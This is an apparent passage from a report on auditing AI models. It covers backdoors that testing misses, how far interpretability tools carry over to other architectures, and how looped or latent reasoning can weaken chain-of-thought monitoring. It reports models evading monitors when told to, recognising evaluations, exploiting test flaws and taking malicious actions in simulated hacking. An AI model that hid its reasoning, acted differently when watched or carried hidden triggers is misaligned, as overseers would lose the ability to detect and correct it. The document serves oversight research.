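- Doctors invented 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that recognised only the difference between invented and real cases would already have an AUC of about 0.83.
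- Their sparse autoencoder learned from only about 63,000 tokens and had some 1,455 features active at once, so it was hardly sparse.

Even so, most of the errors remained after every intervention. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. A developer who finds an error through a probe may therefore do better to retrain the model than to adjust its activations. Until the model is retrained, the probe can alert a person to errors, as Basu and colleagues suggest. If the alert comes early enough, it could help with the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

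### Why finding one mechanism doesn't exclude others

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read loan files, and an auditor finds a feature that responds to the magic sum. When she suppresses it, the model stops approving those applications, which is good evidence that the feature caused the approvals. But the model might contain a second backdoor that responds to a misspelt street name. None of her test files has that misspelling, so the second backdoor stays inactive and her results would be the same without it.

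Backup mechanisms can also mislead an auditor who tests parts one at a time. Suppose a model approves an application if two signals total at least 1, and the magic sum sets both signals to 1. If the auditor removes either signal, the other is still enough for approval, so she would conclude that neither matters.

As Nanda warned, current methods leave part of the model unexplained, such as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error or an attribution graph's correction terms, and a mechanism could also be there. A well-practised bad behaviour might run without producing any telltale words, a limitation acknowledged in the work on the Jacobian lens. Lan and colleagues point to research in which several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well, so an explanation can pass every test and still be only one of several candidates.

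Better standards would help with some of this. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published findings at any time. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, and each claim would be linked to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Some guidelines are already well known. Researchers should run their method on a model with scrambled weights to check that the finding disappears. They should also try several sets of altered prompts and report the cases where an explanation fails. A regulator could use such a list to ask a company which checks it had done. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as proof that a finding is correct, or relying on the system before people have tested it in practice. Even a flawless study of one mechanism wouldn't show that it is the only one.

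### How far auditors can answer the three questions

An auditor can learn a good deal about what a language model does by testing it, as with any other model. With white-box access, she can also use probes to detect known kinds of misuse, with measurable error rates, and check whether good test results depend on the model recognising the test. She can't test every use of a general-purpose model, so her results apply only to the kinds of prompt she tried.

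The most dependable way to find out why a language model gave a particular output is still to change the input and run the model again. Each version needs many runs because the model's answers vary. An attribution graph sometimes shows part of how the model combined the details of a short prompt, but no current tool can do that reliably for a long document.

An auditor who finds nothing can't rule out a hidden flaw, and tests on models with planted flaws give a rough idea of how little a clean result proves. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests found planted flaws 58 per cent of the time. If her method does as well and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. On the hardest group of models, the tools succeeded in 22 per cent of runs on average, and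 at that rate a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent. Both estimates assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

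## How far the tools carry over to other kinds of model

Researchers developed most of these tools on standard transformer language models. Depending on the tool, using it on another kind of model may require a stable place to read activations, labelled examples of what the auditor wants to detect, or outputs that people can judge. Few designs lack all three, so a new architecture may stop one tool from working without affecting another.

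When people call a tool useless on some architecture, they may mean that it failed in tests, that it has worked only on small research models, or that nobody has published a test. Only a failed test is evidence against the tool. Gaps in testing are common because interpretability studies often use small models and often don't check whether results hold across architectures, as Orgad and colleagues complain.

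### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts in a layer and routes each token to 8. This lets a large model run with relatively little compute, and the design has become the dominant way to scale up language models, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026).

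Probes carry over easily to mixture-of-experts models. The experts all add their outputs to the same list of activations, which a probe can read afterwards. Kramár and colleagues have already built working probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which use this design.

If one expert handled medicine and another handled law, an auditor could outline the model's reasoning from a log of which experts the router used, with almost no extra computation. Herbst and colleagues found some support for this idea. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code, using classifiers limited to a few neurons. In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often enough to detect a concept almost perfectly, while standard models usually spread it over many neurons. But they tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent it, so the tokens were already partly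 sorted. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) dispute the idea that each expert has one speciality in *RouterInterp*. For each expert in two models, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with one speciality would have all 20 in one group. On average the features fell into about 11 groups, while a random selection would fall into about 17. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices. Subjects that rarely appear together can probably share an expert without interfering with each other.

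Lasy and colleagues had one language model describe each expert and another use the description to predict whether the expert had run on a passage. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The descriptions scored 0.49 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for the smaller OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always predicting that the expert ran. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts, but the expert was active in half of their test passages, so always answering yes would score 0.67. On Lasy and colleagues' harder test, the Herbst method scored only 0.38 and 0.31. Descriptions like these could help a researcher decide where to look, but they are too unreliable to explain why a loan was refused.

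The router's choices may still help researchers build better tools. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 its own small sparse autoencoder. Together the autoencoders explained 52 per cent of the variation in the experts' outputs, but only 39 per cent when shuffled among the experts. No one has tested whether people can interpret the features the autoencoders found. Developers could also change the experts themselves. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes a router that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons, which should make each step easier to follow.

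None of this rules out a hidden behaviour. An auditor can list the experts that never ran during her tests, but a layer that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible selections. A backdoor could depend on a selection that her tests never produced.

### State-space models

A transformer can look back at the stored activations of every earlier token. A state-space model, such as Mamba, instead keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it with each token. In simplified form,

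new state = α × old state + update from the current token

where α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state survives. If α were always 0.99, a fact at the start of a loan file would have about 5 per cent of its original strength after 300 tokens. In practice α varies, so the model can keep some facts for much longer. An auditor can copy the state at any moment, but it contains overlapping traces of everything the model has read.

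These models also have ordinary activations for each token, which the older tools can read. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried several tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another model with a running state. They pushed activations in a chosen direction to change the output, read the model's provisional predictions at intermediate layers, and tried to recover correct answers from models trained to give false ones under certain conditions. Most of the techniques worked. Recovering the correct answers is encouraging for anyone looking for hidden behaviour, although the researchers already knew what behaviour they had trained into the models.

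Reading the state itself is harder. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders whose features have the same shape as the model's updates. The main test replaced one update with a learned feature and checked whether this kept the model's predictions closer to the originals than deleting the update did. A score of 50 per cent would mean that inserting the feature was no better than deleting the update. Random features did much worse. In the first model in the table, deleting the update worked better than inserting a random feature at least 89 per cent of the time.

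| Model (with number of weights) | Feature beat deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 48% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 45.3% |

The method works on two very small models and fails on two larger ones. In the larger Qwen model, the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than in the small one, so an auditor who checked only the reconstruction error would have trusted the tool that didn't work. Young attributes the failure to the way the autoencoder was trained, not its architecture, and a better training objective may well fix it.

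Repeating the training on the small Qwen model from a different random start produced similar numbers of each type of feature, but fewer than 1 per cent of the individual features matched. Two honest auditors could therefore give a regulator almost entirely different lists of features for the same model.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage at once and revises it over many steps. Google's DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens and takes up to 48 steps, usually 12 to 16. Between steps it passes on the current draft, which people can read, and a vector for each position, which they can't. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 4, the ordinary model Google adapted it from. The paper calculates each model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable points.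 DiffusionGemma's is 28.6 times Gemma 4's if the vectors count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

To find out which figure is more accurate, Engels and colleagues restricted each vector to a blend of the few tokens that the model considered most likely. The restricted model matched the original on tests of mathematics, science and programming when it kept eight tokens, or only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. In responses to 800 user prompts, the tokens above that threshold were mostly guesses at the final wording at that position or nearby. The lower figure therefore seems closer to the truth for this model. They also measured how much a monitor could learn from each model's output, and found the two models similarly monitorable. A rule that a new model must be no harder to monitor than its predecessor would need this sort of comparison, preferably carried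 out by someone other than the company that built both models.

Other diffusion models may be harder to read than DiffusionGemma, whose design pulls its vectors towards those of actual words. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy training on rewards for correct results, could make the vectors much more opaque. They also found early signs of reasoning out of order, which is possible because later parts of a draft can influence earlier ones. A reader therefore can't assume that the model worked out the reasoning at the top of a passage before the answer at the bottom.

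Sparse autoencoders need some adaptation to work on diffusion language models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied two research models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to choose whether to train the autoencoders on positions that were still blank or on those already filled in, and how to apply a feature while the model revised its text. In the deeper layers, using a feature to steer the output typically scored 2 to 10 times as high as in comparable ordinary models, on a measure that combines the presence of the intended concept with the fluency of the text. Some of that advantage may come from repeating the steering at each of 30 steps.

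Probes can also use the extra steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D^2-Monitor*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts in four diffusion models and found that reading all the steps usually worked better than reading only the last. On prompts where a probe's score came close to the decision threshold at any step, its F1 was 10 to 14 points lower than on the others. Their monitor sends prompts with several such steps to a larger probe. A developer can therefore use these steps to identify, with little compute, the decisions it should trust least. Liu and colleagues call safety monitoring for these models "largely unexplored", so a regulator shouldn't treat missing results as evidence that monitoring fails.

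### Images, video and speech

Developers can copy an image model's activations, and most people can judge what a picture shows. Researchers can therefore label features, sometimes by having another AI model summarise what the images that activate a feature have in common. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to follow how concepts develop as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Wang and colleagues cite work in which such features let researchers reliably edit concepts in generated images.

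Some methods produce a heatmap of the pixels that influenced an image model's output, but a radiologist needs a reason in clinical terms. A bright patch over a tumour doesn't show whether the model responded to the tumour's shape or to a marker that a surgeon had left beside it. A hospital can learn more by editing the marker out of the image and running the model again.

Testing is even less likely to find a backdoor in an image model than it was to find the bank's magic sum. There were about 4.9 million possible loan sums, but a greyscale patch of only 5 by 5 pixels has about 10^60 possible patterns, any of which could be a trigger.

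Developers can count a speech model's errors against human transcripts, and a video model's against labelled clips. Results from still images don't show that a feature will keep the same meaning from one video frame to the next, or that a method will work on sound. An auditor would need evidence from the kind of model she is examining.

### Robot policies

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the vectors an auditor can read in such a policy. Each layer has one for each patch of the image, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming movement. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors, then hold one of its features at a high value while the policy runs to see whether the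 policy uses that feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to these policies.

Among the studies that Orgad and colleagues cite, the clearest practical benefit comes from tracing training data instead of activations. Researchers estimated which human demonstrations had made a robot worse, removed them, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data. This helps a developer improve a robot, but it doesn't explain why the robot made a particular mistake, such as dropping a cup.

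A robot's outputs are easy to judge because anyone can see whether it dropped the cup. But physical tests are slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, an auditor needs about 300 attempts without a failure. At two minutes each, that takes 10 hours. The 10,000 tests she ran on the loan model would take two weeks nonstop, and she would have to start again after any significant update. A simulator is much faster, but the simulated kitchen may differ from the real one in ways that matter.

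### Models of proteins and DNA

Protein models process chains of amino acids much as language models process words, and DNA models do the same with genetic letters. Many of these models are transformers, so probes and sparse autoencoders need little modification to work on them. Interpreting the results is harder. Researchers can compare the features they find with databases that record which stretches of known proteins bind to metals or cross cell membranes. A feature that matches nothing in the databases might be noise or undiscovered biology, and very few people could tell which.

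Orgad and colleagues cite a study that extracted new chess concepts from a model and found that expert players could learn them. A chess player can find out in an afternoon whether an idea wins games, but a biologist may need months in a laboratory to learn whether a predicted protein works. Orgad and colleagues list methods for verifying scientific models among the concrete proposals that lack empirical validation. For now, a developer can report how well such a model predicts known results, but that is only weak evidence of how well it predicts results for entirely new sequences.

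### Systems that change after the audit

Some systems are hard to audit less because of their architecture than because they will have changed by the time someone relies on the audit. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that today's oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode. AI systems now usually store memories and communicate with each other in text. Taylor warns in a summary of the report that future systems might store memories as vectors, or keep updating their weights between sessions.

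A text memory might contain the sentence "This applicant missed two payments in 2024", which a bank employee can read and correct. A vector memory could hold the same fact, and much more, in a list of numbers. One token from a vocabulary of 250,000 carries at most 18 bits of information, while a vector of 2,816 numbers, the width of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, has room for about 45,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A model would probably use far less, but an auditor couldn't assume that a short description of the vector covered everything in it. She could still delete the memory, run the application again and see whether the decision changed.

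A bank whose model keeps learning could save a copy each night and later rerun a disputed decision on the version that made it. Six months of copies of a 7-gigabyte model would take about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The bank could also repeat black-box tests on each version. Probes and sparse autoencoders may stop working, because new weights can change what the activations mean. Wang and colleagues found that features stayed stable when developers trained a diffusion model to follow instructions, but that was a single round of training, not months of continual change.

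Groups of agents can behave badly even if each agent passes its own audit. Suppose one agent summarises loan files and leaves out debts below 500 euros, which rarely matter. A second agent approves anyone with a good income and no listed debts, which is reasonable if the list is complete. Together they approve an applicant with thirty debts of 490 euros each. The auditor has to test the agents together to catch this, but there can be many combinations to test, since 20 agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Reading the agents' messages also helps if they are in text, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. If agents exchanged vectors instead, investigators would lose much of that evidence.

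### What auditors can establish for each kind of model

Auditors can change an input and rerun a model without knowing its architecture, so they can partly answer the "why" question for nearly every kind of model. An asterisk in the table marks an entry based on thin evidence, such as one or two studies, tests on small models only, or reasoning about how the tools work that hasn't been directly tested.

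| Kind of model | What does it do? | Why did it give this output? | Can a hidden behaviour be ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts language models | Yes, on the tasks tested | Partly, by changing the input; the router's choices add little* | No |
| State-space models | Yes, on the tasks tested | Partly, by changing the input; reading the state has worked only on very small models* | No* |
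| Diffusion language models | Yes, on the tasks tested | Partly; intermediate drafts may help* | No* |
| Image, video and speech models | Yes, where people agree on the right answer | Partly, by editing the input; labelled features may help* | No |
| Robot policies | Partly, because physical trials are slow | Partly* | No* |
| Protein and DNA models | Partly; new sequences may need laboratory tests | Mostly limited to known biology* | No* |
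| Systems with vector memory | Only with the memory as tested | Partly, by deleting the memory and rerunning* | No* |
| Models that keep learning | Only for the version tested | Partly, if the provider saved that version* | No* |
| Groups of agents | Only for the combinations tested | Partly, while their messages are readable* | No* |

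## Reasoning models whose reasoning may not be written down

Investigators learned why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely by reading what the agents had written while they worked. Agents write such text because a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation between tokens. If developers raise that limit, a model can do more of its reasoning in its activations, and people who read its chain of thought will learn less.

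### Why models write their reasoning down

A transformer with 48 layers can carry out at most 48 layers of computation in sequence before it produces a token. What it computes in the last layer can return to the first only through that token. If a task needs 200 layers of computation in sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They expect that people can, by default, understand this text.

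Models also write down reasoning that they could have done internally. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity and say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on it. Propensity gives a regulator weaker grounds for confidence, because further training could change the habit without making the model less capable.

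Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer. This doesn't directly discourage incriminating text in the chain of thought, which may therefore reveal intentions that the answer leaves out.

Even when a model has to write out steps, the text covers only part of its reasoning. Suppose the bank's language model must add up 40 debts in a loan file. It will probably write down running totals, which an auditor can check. But marking the applicant down because of her postcode may take only one step, which the model can do without writing anything. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about long, complicated behaviour, such as planning a break-in, than about a simple bias.

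This advantage could shrink even if nobody tries to hide anything. A developer who penalises long reasoning to save money may train a model to skip steps. A more capable model can also do more in each pass, so fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might go back to an earlier version if a model becomes harder to monitor during training. They make no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought. Users who see it could report problems, but the developer might then feel pressure to train the model to make the text look safe.

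### How researchers score monitorability

OpenAI uses a framework that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
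- **Outcome tests** check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. Suppose the bank's auditor adds a note to some loan files saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. She runs the files many times with and without the note, and identifies 100 decisions that the note changed and 100 that it didn't. A monitor that reads only the chains of thought flags 70 of the first group and 10 of the second, so it scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores about 0.25.

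Testers repeat this with monitors that see only the model's actions and outputs, and with monitors that see everything, to measure how much the written reasoning adds. But the score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change in the model.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade each chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). An auditor could do this without setting up an experiment. However, a clear and complete chain of thought could get full marks even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

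### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, including Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decrease arises because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, most of the difference disappeared.

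Two tests were exceptions, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that include a patient's opinion. In the health test, the opinion affected Astra's answers, but the justification in its chain of thought appeared independent of the opinion. Such a chain of thought could score well on legibility and coverage while misleading the reader.

A monitor given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to flaws in the tests. A monitor with access to everything generally did worse on Astra.

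OpenAI also tested how well Astra can control its chain of thought. Testers gave it questions with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found the same trend in its own tests, with 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol.

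OpenAI treats this control as an early warning because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the monitorability test. The 60.9 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much Astra's monitorability fell.

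The Institute's measurement of unwritten reasoning is probably more important. The Institute gave the models competition mathematics problems and prevented them from writing any reasoning. Sol solved half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But if the result is roughly right, Astra can do much harder tasks than Sol without writing anything down.

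When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, even against some of the monitors OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests that gave such instructions, but Astra also wrote less in a test that told it about the monitor but not to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so it believes the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

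OpenAI released Astra partly because it did better than Sol on alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer and users intend.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The first two rows mainly concern what the models did. The third is weaker evidence about a model that writes less, because OpenAI's monitor judged the models' chains of thought. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

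Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned being evaluated. In the UK Institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access.

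OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

### How a loop replaces written steps

Suppose the bank's model must find out who ultimately owns the applicant's employer. According to the file, Alder owns the employer, Birch owns Alder, and Cedar owns Birch. A toy model could store its current position as four numbers, one for each company, with a 1 for the company it has reached. One layer looks up the owner, which moves the 1 along by one place:

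| Passes through the layer | Activations | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | the employer |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Alder |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Birch |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Cedar |

If the model uses the layer once per token, it has to write "Alder", then "Birch", then "Cedar", and a monitor can follow the search. With recurrent depth, it can use the layer three times before producing a token and write "Cedar" straight away. The other two owners appear only in its activations. Anyone could read this toy model's activations, but a real model's activations consist of thousands of numbers, each of which may contribute to many concepts.

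Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give a formula for the number of layers a token passes through:

effective depth = layers used once + loops × looped layers

Ouro-2.6B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, loops through all 48 of its layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. A developer can add loops without adding weights. For example, researchers trained a model called Huginn with an average of 32 loops, and it could use 64.

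Some experimental models do part of a task without writing any text. During that part, the model feeds the vector of final activations from each pass back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Researchers call this continuous thought. It is a more extreme form of latent reasoning than looping, because a looped model still has to produce a token after each set of loops. A 48-layer model that feeds back 500 vectors before its first word could do 24,000 layers of computation in sequence without producing any text for a monitor to read.

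### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's design

The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which The Information published at the start of September 2026. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compares the technique to the one behind Huginn.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Their statement nearly confirms that Astra uses looping. The system card refers to "any architectural changes", but its account of Astra's data and training doesn't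 describe the architecture.

The number of loops is unknown. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four, based on Pachocki's statement. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thinks the journalist may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's comparison because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a factor of two would allow up to 200.

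OpenAI's system card for Astra quotes the model's chains of thought. Kahn's claim that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer therefore can't be true of Astra.

### Whether looping caused the decline

Pachocki said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and correlated with Astra's ability to work without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it.

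This explanation is incomplete because OpenAI's statement about architecture covers control, while the decline in monitorability came mostly from shorter reasoning. The extra depth from looping could help a model do without written steps, so the correlation with unwritten reasoning doesn't rule out looping as a cause. Comparing versions of Astra with and without the architectural changes would test this, but OpenAI's account of Astra's monitorability doesn't include such a comparison.

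Raschka argues that reusing layers doesn't itself suppress visible reasoning. Reusing them more times might let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but so might making the model larger. If he is right, avoiding layer reuse wouldn't protect written reasoning for long, since companies are also making their models more capable in other ways.

According to Kahn, several experts worry less about Astra itself than about where the technique might lead. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, as saying he was extremely worried but didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models.

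Wang and colleagues tested the effect of loops directly, using Ouro models because researchers can change the number of loops after training. They compared each model at its normal four loops with six and eight. With each question, they included the right answer but presented it as the user's guess. A monitor then checked the chain of thought for an acknowledgment that the model had relied on the guess.

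Their score adjusts for questions the model could have answered unaided. Suppose it answers correctly in 40 per cent of runs without the guess and in 80 per cent with it. The guess then accounts for at least half of the correct answers, so the monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags 30 per cent, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. Unlike g-mean², this score has no penalty for false alarms.

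The researchers also told the models not to mention the guess. The table shows how the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B, then scored on the three kinds of task where more loops made the clearest difference.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

With more loops, the models more often described the guess as a check on their own work, or didn't mention it. Changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning didn't explain the drop. The scores stayed fairly stable on the other five kinds of task.

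Wang and colleagues then compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without instructions to conceal the guess, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81.4 per cent and the others between 67.2 and 76.9 per cent. So a looped model isn't always harder to monitor than an ordinary one.

Neither experiment settles the question for Astra. Nanbeige differs from the other models in its training data and in many other ways, and running Ouro with eight loops, twice its normal setting, might itself cause odd behaviour. All of the looped models are also very small. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kuhn and colleagues found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. Looping can probably reduce monitorability on some tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that it did so in Astra.

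### Attempts to read looped and latent models

An auditor might make up for missing text by reading the activations between loops. Ouro can stop after any of its loops, so software can turn the activations after each loop into a word. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* tried this informally with Ouro-2.6B. For more than 95 per cent of tokens, the word was the same after every loop. A monitor could concentrate on the rest, where the extra loops changed the word. But many of those changes only affected the phrasing, and the words alone don't show why the model made a change.

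*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) provides more systematic evidence from small models. Researchers could read stored facts earlier in looped models than in ordinary ones of equal depth. When they trained a model to give an answer after every loop, the facts were almost as readable after the first loop as at the end.

The researchers also changed the activations that represented an intermediate fact, and this affected the final answer. In the ownership example, this would be like replacing Birch with another company and getting a different final owner. Developers may therefore be able to build loops that are easier to inspect, though nobody has shown this for a large model.

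Probes also work to some extent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could predict if an Ouro model would answer correctly. On a scale where guessing scores 0.28, probes on some of the early layers scored 0.40 to 0.47 after the first loop and 0.59 to 0.64 by the third or fourth. But at the earliest layer, a probe trained on the first loop scored 0.18 to 0.25 lower when applied to the fourth. A developer who adds loops would therefore have to retest the probes and perhaps retrain them.

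These scores call for some caution because probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 0.33 to 0.42, when they should have done no better than guessing. The author hasn't found out why. The probe at one early layer beat this control by only 0.06 on the first loop and 0.19 on the fourth.

Results may also differ between looped designs. Some models receive the prompt once and then work only from their own activations, while others receive it again on every loop. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) apply five interpretability methods to eight models, covering both types. They say the analysis of looped models is still at an early stage.

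Researchers disagree more sharply about continuous thought. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which covers models with up to 8 billion weights, argues that the vectors have meanings and can be used to steer the model. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier researchers had attributed to latent reasoning also appear in comparable models without recurrence, and even in untrained ones. An auditor who finds such a pattern hasn't necessarily found the model's reasoning.

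The two findings are compatible, because changing a vector can change the answer even if people have misread what the vector means. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also found that the vectors often influence the answer through only a few directions. If a method describes everything in a vector, much of the description could therefore be about parts that don't affect the answer.

Activation patching is a stricter way to find which activations a model needs to reach its answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies it to a model that produces six vectors before it answers. The researchers run the model on a normal input and on an altered one that makes it fail, then copy one activation from the first run into the second. If the model then answers correctly, that activation carried information it needed. Testing six vectors this way is manageable, but a long task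 might involve thousands, and an auditor would have to repeat the test for each kind of input.

### Whether such designs will spread

The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report on loss of oversight, by Taylor and colleagues, leaves open whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. The Institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists this among the main disagreements between the 25 experts the team interviewed. Some of them work for leading AI developers, so even people close to the decisions disagree.

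The report finds that existing oversight methods still largely work on today's systems, but it identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties these methods rely on, so some of this weakening could go unnoticed.

Companies have commercial reasons to adopt such designs. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. He adds that competitors find it harder to copy a model when they can't see all of its reasoning.

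Published research is less clear about the benefits of looping many times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-compiled survey of published models. According to the survey, some designs get worse after three to six loops, and Loopie, the largest looped model with published details, uses only two. If this holds for frontier models, companies may settle on a few loops and lose only some of the written reasoning, which would be a much smaller change than continuous thought.

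### The three audit questions

Auditors can test what a reasoning model does whether or not it writes its reasoning down. But they also read the chain of thought to see whether the model recognised that it was being tested, as Apollo did with Astra. If a future model stops writing down that it recognises a test, auditors will find it harder to tell whether it would behave as well outside the test.

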